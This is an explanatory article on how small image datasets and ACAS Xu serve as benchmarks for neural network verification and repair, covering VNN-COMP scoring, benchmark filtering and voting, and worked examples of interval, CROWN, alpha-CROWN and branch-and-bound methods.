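# Small image datasets as tests for neural network verification and repair, and what carries over to larger networks

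## What verification and repair do, and the datasets used to test them

Neural network verification uses a program, the verifier, to prove that a neural network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set. Neural network repair changes a trained network to remove a known error. The two go together in practice because a verifier often finds the error to be repaired and can then check whether the repair worked. Researchers test both mostly on small networks that classify small images, such as handwritten digits or road signs.

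### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network computes in layers. The first layer holds the input, for an image one number per pixel (three if the image is in colour), and every later layer computes its values from the layer before. Layer i has a table of numbers, the weight matrix Wᵢ, and a list of offsets, the bias vector Bᵢ. If Vᵢ₋₁ stands for the values of the previous layer, then

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ).

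ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually doesn't use it. Each value inside a layer belongs to one neuron. The weights and biases are the network's parameters; training sets them, and afterwards they stay fixed. A classification network has one output neuron for each label, and its answer is the label with the largest output.

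In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) use an example network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases. For the input ⟨3, 4⟩, the hidden neurons compute ReLU(3 − 2·4) = 0 and ReLU(2·3 − 4) = 2. The first output is the first hidden value minus the second, and the second output is the reverse. The outputs are therefore ⟨−2, 2⟩, and the network picks label 2.

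A specification consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write it as "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))", where f is the network, X the set of inputs and ψ the condition. The specification that researchers study most is local robustness. It takes one particular input x₀ and demands:

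for all x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, the label of x equals the label of x₀.

The norm ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. Limiting it to ε, the perturbation radius, lets every pixel in an image change at the same time, each by at most ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/255 lets each pixel move up or down by one level, since computers usually store brightness in 256 levels.

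The network small enough to work through by hand gives an example of such a proof. For x₀ = ⟨3, 4⟩ and ε = 0.5, the first hidden neuron receives x₁ − 2x₂, which is at most 3.5 − 7 = −3.5, so it always outputs zero. The second receives 2x₁ − x₂, which is at least 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. The second output is therefore always positive and the first always negative, so label 2 wins at every point in the square around x₀. At ε = 1, label 2 no longer wins everywhere in the square, because the input ⟨2, 5⟩ sends both hidden neurons to zero and the outputs tie.

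A network can be locally robust at an input it misclassifies. For example, a network that labeled every image a seven would be locally robust everywhere. The usual score is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness at a given ε.

### What a verifier can answer

Most verifiers turn the question round and look for a counterexample, an allowed input whose output breaks the specification. There are three possible answers. "Proved" means that no counterexample exists. "Violated" comes with a concrete counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" covers everything else, including running out of time. (Papers often write UNSAT for the first and SAT for the second, because the query that the program tries to satisfy is the existence of an error. This confuses nearly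 everybody at first.)

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), and much of the field's vocabulary comes from its rules. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) defines an instance as one network, one specification and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. In that year's competition, a correct "proved" or "violated" scored 10 points, "unknown" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −150.

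The heavy penalty protects soundness. A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false specification. It is complete if it always reaches a definite result, given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete. They calculate a range that contains every possible output but may be wider than the true range. If the whole range is acceptable, the specification holds. If part of it is unacceptable, the method cannot determine whether any real input produces an output in that part, so it returns "unknown", even when the specification is true.

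Complete methods get past this by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every neuron. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that their case-splitting procedure was sound and complete for ReLU networks. However, completeness guarantees an answer only if the verifier has enough time, and with a limit of two minutes a complete verifier also often returns "unknown".

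An ordinary test is much weaker than any of this because it covers only one input. Checking a 784-pixel image by brute force, using only the two extreme values for each pixel, would require testing 2⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 237 digits, and would still leave out all the values in between.

Adversarial attacks are a more targeted way to search for counterexamples. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the input by a small step in the direction that most worsens the network's answer, while keeping the input inside the allowed set. Finding a counterexample proves that the network violates the property, but failing to find one does not by itself show that none exists.

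Two benchmarks from the developers of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 competition, show how wide this gap is. SoundnessBench contains networks built with hidden counterexamples that projected gradient descent struggles to find. Every specification in it is false, so a verifier that answers "proved" probably has a bug. The other benchmark contains vision transformers, image networks built on the attention mechanism that language models also use. For each of two networks, the developers kept 100 images on which an attack with 1,000 restarts had found no error and a simple bounding method had given no proof.

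At least one 2025 entrant, SobolBox, worked by sampling. It tests well-spread inputs, refines the most promising ones, and may then answer "proved" with what its developer calls high confidence. It is unsound by the definition above, as its own description states. Such a tool can be useful for finding errors, but its "proved" answers are only well-founded guesses.

### Repair, and why retraining is something else

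The simplest repair task is to take a list of inputs that a network misclassifies, with the correct label for each, and produce a new network that classifies them all correctly. Goldberger and colleagues also ask for the smallest possible change to the weights, arguing that a small change is less likely to disturb behaviour that was already fine.

Repairing a network so that its outputs are acceptable on a whole region is harder than repairing it at listed points. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives algorithms for both tasks, called pointwise repair and polytope repair (a polytope is a region with flat sides, such as a box), and both come with a proof that the new network meets the specification. Correcting a thousand listed points doesn't guarantee acceptable outputs at the points between them, but a loop can extend repair from points to a region. A verifier checks the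 region and returns a counterexample, the repair method corrects that point together with all the earlier ones, and the verifier checks again. The region is repaired if the verifier proves that no counterexamples remain, but the loop may not converge and may have to be stopped.

The obvious alternative is to collect more examples of the failure and retrain the network. Terminology varies, and *PRUNE* (2025) counts retraining as one kind of repair, alongside changing selected weights and attaching a small extra network as a patch. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that retraining does not always correct the targeted defect, and *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) notes that it often takes a lot of computation. Retraining also involves chance, and it may need the original training data, which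 is a problem if the network came from a third party or the data are private. Goldberger and colleagues worry that the retrained network may be very different from the old one, even where the old one behaved acceptably.

This last worry also applies to repair. A repair can lower a network's accuracy on inputs it was not meant to affect, and researchers call this loss drawdown. The developers of the repair tool NeuRecover, who wrote the experience report, knew of no earlier study that had repaired faults without breaking anything that worked before.

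### The image datasets

An image dataset contains only pictures and labels, not specifications. To make an instance, a benchmark builder trains a network on the dataset, takes a test image (normally one that the network classifies correctly), picks an ε and sets a time limit. The difficulty of the instance depends on the image, the network and ε together. The following table gives the input sizes and, as a sample, the sizes of the networks in Kaulen and colleagues' 2025 competition.

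| Dataset | What the images show | Input values | Classes | Parameters of competition networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 575,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 1.1 million |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects and living things, 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, scaled to between 30×30 and 64×64, colour | 2,700 to 12,288 | 43 | 0.9 to 1.8 million |
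| TinyImageNet | Photographs, 64×64, colour | 9,408 | 200 | 3.6 million |
| ImageNet | Photographs, usually cut to 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 138 million |

A full TinyImageNet picture has 12,288 values, but the competition's overview lists 9,408, which matches a 56×56 crop. The traffic-sign networks are binarized (almost all their weights are either +1 or −1), so their parameter counts are not directly comparable with those of the other networks. The ImageNet row covers only one network, VGG-16, which is an old and well-studied design. Some of its specifications let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 values change at once.

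Many of the test networks are also smaller than their parameter counts suggest. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures in the table are for one plain design with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), the MNIST networks have 512 and 1,024 neurons and the CIFAR-10 networks have between 3,172 and 6,756. The paper describes both datasets as standard in the verification community. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which covers finding the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour, examines just 31 neurons in the MNIST network in its experiments. It lists MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB as standard verification benchmarks, along with TaxiNet, where the network outputs a number instead of a label.

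### ACAS Xu

Many papers test on the ACAS Xu networks, which do not process images, alongside the image datasets. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified avionics hardware. They explored neural networks as a replacement and produced a prototype of 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

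Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 hidden neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as VGG-16. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

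Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks that differ considerably from local robustness. Property 3, for instance, covers every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost exactly ahead and coming closer, with both aircraft flying fast. It requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score in these situations. An engineer would recognise this as a safety requirement. An image specification requires only that small changes to one picture do not change its label, because nobody knows how to define the set of all pictures of a seven in terms of pixels.

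The 2017 results include all three kinds of answer. Katz and colleagues proved property 3 on all 42 networks to which it applied. The check of property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, timed out on the one network tested. That property covers every angle and all distances up to 60,760 feet. Property 8 was false, and the counterexample confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations.

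Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. The verifier found counterexamples on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The error was in the specification, and a verifier cannot detect errors of that kind.

The same team also tested one of the networks for local robustness at five arbitrarily chosen inputs. They proved the network robust around one input at a radius of 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05. They proved it robust around another input at 0.1, but that proof took about four hours, compared with six seconds at 0.01. They concluded that acceptable radii would have to be set separately for each input.

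These networks are still used as a benchmark. Applying the first four properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each gives 186 instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists the same set and allows 116 seconds for each instance, whereas some of the original runs took days.

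## Why small image datasets became the standard test

Verification researchers began with small networks because the computation needed for exact verification grows very quickly with network size. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network meets a specification is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

3-SAT is a well-known member of this family. The task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a long list holds, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". ReLU neurons can encode these clauses. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. With one such neuron per clause, their sum is 0 only if every clause holds. Two more neurons per variable rule out values between 0 and 1, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero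 at both ends and positive in between. A verifier that finds an input that makes all these terms zero has therefore solved the logic problem. The SAT ReLU benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe contains 100 networks with one neuron per clause and two per variable. Half of the formulas have a solution.

However, NP-completeness only concerns the worst case and doesn't explain the preference for image datasets, which has more to do with convenience. If small tasks were all that mattered, ACAS Xu, with five inputs, would be a better choice than an MNIST network with 784. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The same competition includes two-level lattice networks, which have two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, but their special structure allows fast verification algorithms.

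### What image datasets make easy

Small image classifiers take little compute to train, and anyone with the data can retrain them. The CORA benchmark, for example, uses one network design trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with three training methods for each dataset. Two of the methods are meant to make the network easier to verify. Training nine large networks this way would take far more compute.

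Many researchers download networks instead of training their own. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, collected 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from public repositories to compare verifiers, and 60 of them came from the repository of one older verifier, ERAN. The networks used in tests are less varied than one might expect, given how little compute they take to train.

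Labels save even more work, because the label of a test image and a choice of ε complete a local robustness specification. Other fields lack this shortcut. In the ml4acopf benchmark, a network predicts settings for a power grid, and the benchmark's builders had to write down four kinds of physical and operating limits. The competition's file format had no sine or cosine, so they built the formulas for these limits into the network itself. Another team wanted to verify a database index made of several small networks, but verifiers could not easily handle the switch from one network to the next, so the team trained one larger network to replace them. Image classifiers fit the format without such changes. However, the label was given to only one picture, and the specification assumes that every picture within ε of it should have the same label, which becomes less certain as ε grows.

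ε also works as a difficulty setting. The traffic-sign benchmark has only three images for each of its three networks, but five radii turn them into 45 instances. The setting means different things on different datasets, though. König's main comparison used an ε of 0.012, about three brightness levels out of 255, everywhere. On MNIST networks with ReLUs and no pooling layers, the verifiers that run on ordinary processors solved 1,913 tasks between them, and 1,744 of those were proofs. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks they solved 972, of which 946 were counterexamples. The same ε made MNIST mainly a test of proving and CIFAR-10 mainly a test of finding errors.

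A counterexample from an image dataset is itself a picture, so anyone can check that, for example, a perturbed seven still looks like a seven. Counterexamples from other domains are harder to check. In the text benchmark safeNLP, the allowed inputs form a box in a 30-dimensional space of sentence embeddings, and a point in that box may not correspond to any sentence. The power-grid team notes that its perturbations do not exactly follow physical laws, so a violation might describe a grid that cannot exist. Looking at the picture only helps to judge whether the specification was sensible.

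Old datasets also allow some comparison with old results, though changes to the benchmarks and scoring rules limit it. The CIFAR-100 benchmark dates from 2022 and has since lost two of its four networks. The competition's organisers have also raised the penalty for wrong answers and dropped a bonus for speed. Kaulen and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

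### How a competition benchmark is made

The VNN-COMP organisers ask anyone who proposes a benchmark to supply network files, specification files and a script. The networks are in ONNX, a common exchange format that stores their operations and weights. The specifications are in VNN-LIB, a text format that describes the counterexample instead of the desired behaviour. For an MNIST image, the file gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the 784 inputs and the condition that a label other than the correct one scores highest.

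The script selects instances using a random seed, so the organisers can generate a fresh set. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams chose their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public, so a team can tune its tool to a type of network but not to the final images.

The proposer also sets the time limits, which may total at most six hours per benchmark. That is enough for 1,080 safeNLP tasks at 20 seconds each, or 200 CIFAR-100 tasks at 100 seconds each. The VGG16 benchmark has 18 tasks with an average limit of 20 minutes, so any percentage reported for it is based on only 18 cases. All tools run on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and the organisers allow for each tool's start-up time.

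The points for each answer (10 if correct, −150 if wrong) are only the start of the calculation. The organisers add up a tool's points on a benchmark, divide by the points of the best tool on that benchmark and multiply by 100. The overall score is the sum over all benchmarks in the track. This has some odd effects:

- A benchmark score of 100 means that no other tool did better that year. The tool may still have left most of the instances undecided.
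- Every benchmark has the same weight. If the best tool solves everything, one VGG16 instance is worth as much as 60 safeNLP instances.
- One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, which is nearly all of a small benchmark. A tool with doubts about its own result does better to return "unknown".

### Filtering

A random sample of test images contains many easy tasks, which benchmark builders often remove. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team dropped every image that CROWN, a simple form of bound propagation, could already prove. For CIFAR-100, they kept a share of images with known counterexamples, about 18%, to catch verifiers that wrongly answer "proved". The vision transformer filter, described earlier, also removed images that an attack could break. The power-grid team adjusted the perturbation size and the permitted violation until a simple attack failed.

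Once a benchmark has been filtered, the share of its instances that a tool solves no longer estimates certified accuracy. *Challenging Certified Training*, a benchmark new in 2026, reports results for α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On the hardest network, a wide CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN timed out on 1,433 tasks. It would score close to zero on a benchmark made only of those timeouts, even though it decided about 86% of all the tasks for that network.

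Filtering can also favour some tools, because the filter is a verification method. Removing every image that CROWN can verify takes some easy points away from bound propagation tools. It also hides any weakness that a competitor might have had on those images. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The people who choose the filters often enter tools themselves. Teams with an entry in the 2025 competition proposed 12 of its 25 benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team alone proposed seven.

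### Voting

Since 2024, the competition has had two tracks. The teams that enter tools vote on the proposed benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half the teams join the regular track, and those with fewer votes, but at least one, go to the extended track. The organisers score both tracks, but the overall ranking for 2025 is based on total scores from only the 16 regular benchmarks.

In the 2025 competition, the VGG16, vision transformer and traffic sign benchmarks each received less than half the votes, so the largest image network and the only transformer classifiers did not affect the overall ranking. A team whose tool cannot load a transformer has little reason to vote for one, so the regular track probably favours networks that most tools already support.

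This changed in 2026, when all three of these image sets were in the regular track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. One likely reason for the change is that tools support more kinds of network. Five of the 13 tools were entered in every benchmark, compared with two of seven the year before. Four of the six extended benchmarks are new and exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the format that can express nonlinear conditions and properties involving several networks.

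### What the benchmarks contain

Sorting the 25 benchmarks of 2025 by task gives the following picture.

| Task | Number | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 8 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA, VGG16, traffic signs, vision transformers, MetaRoom, Dist Shift |
| Other image tasks | 2 | Yolo (object detection), cGAN (image generation) |
| Control | 4 | ACAS Xu, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU, cersyve |
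| Power grids and maintenance | 2 | ml4acopf, Collins RUL |
| Computer systems and security | 2 | NN4Sys, MalBeWare |
| Text | 1 | safeNLP |
| Tests of the verifiers themselves | 4 | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, ReluSplitter, TLL Verify Bench |
| Task not stated | 2 | CCTSDB, Collins Aerospace |

By König's count, six of the 12 benchmarks in 2022 tested the local robustness of image classifiers. The comparable number for 2025 is eight, or six without MetaRoom (where the camera moves) and Dist Shift (where a second network distorts the digits). Image classification has fallen from half of the benchmarks to between a quarter and a third, mainly because people added benchmarks for other tasks. In 2026, nine of the 30 benchmarks were for image classification.

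The competition uses more varied benchmarks than related research papers do. König observes that the benchmark in local robustness work is still most often a classifier trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

### Too easy or too hard

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University argue that many existing benchmarks no longer work well for evaluating modern verifiers, because the instances are often too easy or too hard and the networks lack architectural variety. An instance can't be used to tell good tools from bad ones if every tool solves it or none does.

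Their answer is ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network into an equivalent one on which the same specification is harder to verify. It does this by turning stable neurons, whose input never changes sign within the allowed set, into unstable ones. A simple identity shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 2 and 6. The neuron is stable, and a verifier can treat it as a plain linear function. But for every number z,

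ReLU(z) = ReLU(4 + ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z)).

The right-hand side gives the same output, but its two inner neurons receive inputs between −2 and 2, so a verifier has to approximate the neurons or split the problem into cases.

The benchmark adds redundant neurons to networks from older instances, including ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, without changing the functions they compute, and allows three times the original time limit. Any extra difficulty must therefore come from how the network computes its function. The benchmark adds little variety, however, because the rewritten networks are still fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The difficulty is also artificial, since nobody would train a network with such redundant neurons, and a verifier that could recognise the pattern could undo the rewriting.

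SuperSimple, a 2026 entry, runs a projected gradient descent attack, then two forms of bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if neither method gives an answer. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, suggests treating a benchmark as largely solved if SuperSimple can handle almost all of its instances. SuperSimple finished ninth of 13, ahead of nnenum, a complete verifier that had come fourth in 2024. But SuperSimple entered every benchmark and nnenum entered only 12, so the ranking doesn't show that SuperSimple is the better verifier.

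### How far rankings depend on the networks

König's comparison provides the most direct evidence on rankings. It ran eight complete verifiers, each with default settings and one hour per task, using about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics-card time. The table shows how many tasks each verifier solved on ReLU networks without pooling layers, out of 2,500 for each dataset.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
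|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | Processor | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | Processor | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | Processor | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | Processor | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | Processor | 358 | 307 |
| α,β-CROWN | Graphics card | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | Graphics card | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | Graphics card | 1,188 | 2,332 |

The tools rank very differently on the two datasets. BaDNB goes from last to first among the graphics-card tools, and nnenum falls from a close second to last among the others. Testing only on MNIST would therefore lead to different recommendations than testing only on CIFAR-10.

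Some of this ranking has little to do with the quality of the algorithms. Neurify could not read the image format of many MNIST networks, which accounts for most of the MNIST tasks it failed to solve. Nearly all the solved CIFAR-10 tasks had counterexamples, so BaDNB's lead on that dataset mostly shows that it was better at finding errors. The ranking might well have been different with a smaller ε.

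König also measured each verifier's marginal contribution, which is the number of tasks that it solves and no other verifier in the comparison does. α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST tasks of any tool, but its marginal contribution among the three tools that run on graphics cards was zero, because at least one of the other two solved each task that it did. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB solved 250 tasks that neither of the others could.

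König concludes that the best verifiers strongly complement each other. The results for GPU tools on CIFAR-10 support this, but the gains from combining tools are modest elsewhere. Running VeriNet and nnenum for half an hour each on MNIST solves 1,817 tasks, 18 more than running VeriNet alone for an hour. The best pair of CPU tools on CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet, solves 963 tasks instead of 915.

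α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The lower places depend more on the rules and on how many benchmarks a tool can enter. In 2025, nnenum solved 1,596 regular instances and NNV solved 1,101, but NNV ranked higher because it took part in 15 benchmarks and nnenum in 11. The two swapped places when the organisers allowed a tiny rounding tolerance in counterexamples. Sasaki and co-authors, who report on a related competition for neural networks in control systems, acknowledge that their choice of benchmarks may favour some tools.

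Tuning matters too. König used default settings, as an ordinary user would, whereas competition teams adapt their tools to benchmarks they have already seen. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled a month between the vote on benchmarks and the deadline for tool scripts. The runner-up that year was vibecheck, a new verifier built in two months by two people at Stony Brook University using the AI programming tool Claude Code. Public networks and automatic scoring probably helped, since they let a developer measure the effect of every change immediately.

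## How a verifier decides one image

The leading verifiers work in stages. They first calculate rough limits on the network's possible outputs, which takes little compute, and tighten these limits if they are too wide to settle the question. If the tighter limits are still too wide, the verifiers split the problem into cases. α,β-CROWN, which has won every competition since 2021, follows this order, and its name refers to two of the stages.

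A verifier works with margins, each of which is the output for the correct label minus the output for one other label. An MNIST network has ten labels, so it has nine margins, and the correct label has the highest output throughout the allowed set if all nine stay above zero. For each margin, the verifier looks for a lower bound, a number that the margin never falls below in that set. A lower bound above zero proves that the margin stays positive, but a negative one doesn't settle whether it does.

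Verifiers often run a quick attack first, since finding a counterexample makes the rest of the verification unnecessary. But attacks can miss counterexamples. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight. Projected gradient descent with 200 steps and 10 restarts found no error at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same ε that made the network classify the image as a two.

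The two-input network of Goldberger and colleagues is small enough to follow every stage by hand. If z₁ and z₂ stand for the values that enter the ReLUs, then

z₁ = x₁ − 2x₂, z₂ = 2x₁ − x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂),

and the outputs are h₁ − h₂ and h₂ − h₁. The input ⟨3, 4⟩ has label 2, so the only margin is 2(h₂ − h₁). At ⟨3, 4⟩ it equals 4.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest form of bound propagation stores an interval for every value in the network, written as a centre μ and a radius r. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the new centres and radii are

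μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The limits are then μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, both inputs have radius ε. The centre of z₁ is 3 − 8 = −5 and the centre of z₂ is 6 − 4 = 2. Both have radius ε + 2ε = 3ε. At ε = 0.5, z₁ stays negative and z₂ lies in [0.5, 3.5], so both neurons are stable. The margin is 2z₂, which lies in [1, 7], and this proves label 2, as before.

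The same proof works for every ε below 2/3. At ε = 2/3 the lower limit of z₂ reaches zero, and the input ⟨7/3, 14/3⟩ does make both outputs zero, so here the intervals give the exact radius at which the proof stops being possible.

They are rarely that good. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a simple example of what goes wrong. Let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Then y₁ and y₂ each lie in [−2, 2], and adding the two intervals puts y₁ + y₂ in [−4, 4]. But y₁ + y₂ is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. Intervals don't record which inputs produce their extreme values, so adding them allows y₁ and y₂ to both be 2, even though y₁ is 2 only at ⟨1, 1⟩, where y₂ is 0.

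The excess grows with depth. If a network applied this layer ten times in a row, the true outputs would lie in [−32, 32], but the intervals would be [−1024, 1024].

Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this by merging the last layer with the specification. Suppose the outputs for two labels are h + 1 and h, where h lies in [0, 5]. Bounding the outputs separately gives [1, 6] and [0, 5], and therefore a lower bound of −4 on the margin. Subtracting the formulas first shows that the margin is always 1.

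### Linear bounds

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that bounds each value with linear formulas in the inputs instead of two numbers. For y₁ + y₂, this gives 2x₁ and therefore the true range.

ReLUs make this harder, because a function with a kink isn't linear. A stable ReLU causes no trouble, since it equals either z or 0 throughout the allowed set. If the ReLU is unstable, with limits l < 0 < u on its input, CROWN encloses it between two lines:

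αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. It is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l).

The method then works backwards from the margin, which is a linear formula in the outputs of the last hidden layer. It replaces each ReLU with a positive coefficient by its lower line and each ReLU with a negative coefficient by its upper line, so the formula's value cannot increase. It then uses the layer's weights to rewrite the formula in terms of the previous layer, and repeats these steps until the formula contains only the inputs, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + c. The smallest value of this formula in the allowed set is its value at x₀ minus ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …). The limits l and u for each hidden neuron come from the same procedure, with that neuron in place of the margin.

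At ε = 1 the example needs this relaxation. Now z₁ lies in [−8, −2], so h₁ is still 0, but z₂ lies in [−1, 5] and is unstable. Its two lines are

αz₂ ≤ h₂ ≤ 5(z₂ + 1)/6.

The margin is 2h₂, which is at least 2αz₂, and since z₂ can fall to −1, the lower bound is −2α.

The result depends entirely on α. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For the interval [−1, 5], that area is 0.5 with α = 1 and 12.5 with α = 0, so their rule gives α = 1. The resulting bound is −2, which is worse than the 0 from plain intervals, so the line with the smallest area isn't the best one for this margin.

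### Optimised slopes

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats every slope α as adjustable. Its method, known as α-CROWN, computes the bound, adjusts the slopes slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the optimisation stops early or ends with mediocre slopes.

In the example at ε = 1, lowering α from 1 to 0 raises the bound from −2 to 0. No method can prove a higher bound, because the outputs tie at ⟨2, 5⟩ and the true minimum is 0.

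Whether a margin of 0 is enough depends on the specification. Xu and colleagues require the margin to be at least zero, which would make the label proved at ε = 1. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) requires it to be above zero, which would make ⟨2, 5⟩ a counterexample. The network doesn't determine which label a tie gets, since Goldberger and colleagues allow either. Ties fill a triangle with corners at ⟨2, 4⟩, ⟨2, 5⟩ and ⟨2.5, 5⟩, which is a sixteenth of the square. Label 1 has the strictly higher output only when ε exceeds 4. At ε = 5, the input ⟨0, −1⟩ gives the outputs 1 and −1.

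A larger square shows the limits of optimised slopes. At ε = 2, z₁ lies in [−11, 1] and z₂ in [−4, 8], so both neurons are unstable. The table gives each method's lower bound on the margin.

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| CROWN with the fixed rule for α | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| α-CROWN | 1 | 0 | −4/3 |
| True minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interval bound of −2 combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, but h₁ reaches 1 only at ⟨5, 2⟩, where h₂ is 8. The α-CROWN bound is tighter but still negative. Its worst point is ⟨1, 2⟩, where h₁ is 0 but the upper line allows values up to 2/3. Adjusting α doesn't help there, because α only tilts the lower line.

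Before α-CROWN, complete verifiers usually got their bounds from linear programming, which finds the exact minimum of a linear formula under linear constraints. For an unstable ReLU, the constraints are h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line, which together form a triangle. If the limits l and u stay fixed, the best possible slopes give the same bound as the linear program. But α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes in early layers to tighten the limits of later neurons, which shrinks their triangles. A linear program can't do this because the problem would no longer be linear if l and u were variables. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN could therefore give tighter bounds than a linear program built on ordinary limits. Its calculations also run well on graphics cards.

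### Branch and bound

If the bound is still negative, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is negative and one where it isn't. The neuron's ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation.

In the example at ε = 2, splitting on z₁ is enough:

- If z₁ < 0, then h₁ = 0 and the margin is 2h₂. With α = 0, its lower bound is 0.
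- If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = z₁. With α = 1, the margin is at least 2z₂ − 2z₁ = 2(x₁ + x₂), which is at least 6 in the square.

The margin is therefore never negative, and label 1 never wins outright. The two cases need opposite values of α, which is part of why splitting helps.

One split is rarely enough on a real network. Xu and colleagues' verifier keeps a list of undecided cases, takes a batch of them, splits each in two and computes bounds for all the new cases at once on a graphics card. It drops the cases it has proved and puts the others back on the list. It stops when the list is empty, when it finds a real counterexample, or when time runs out.

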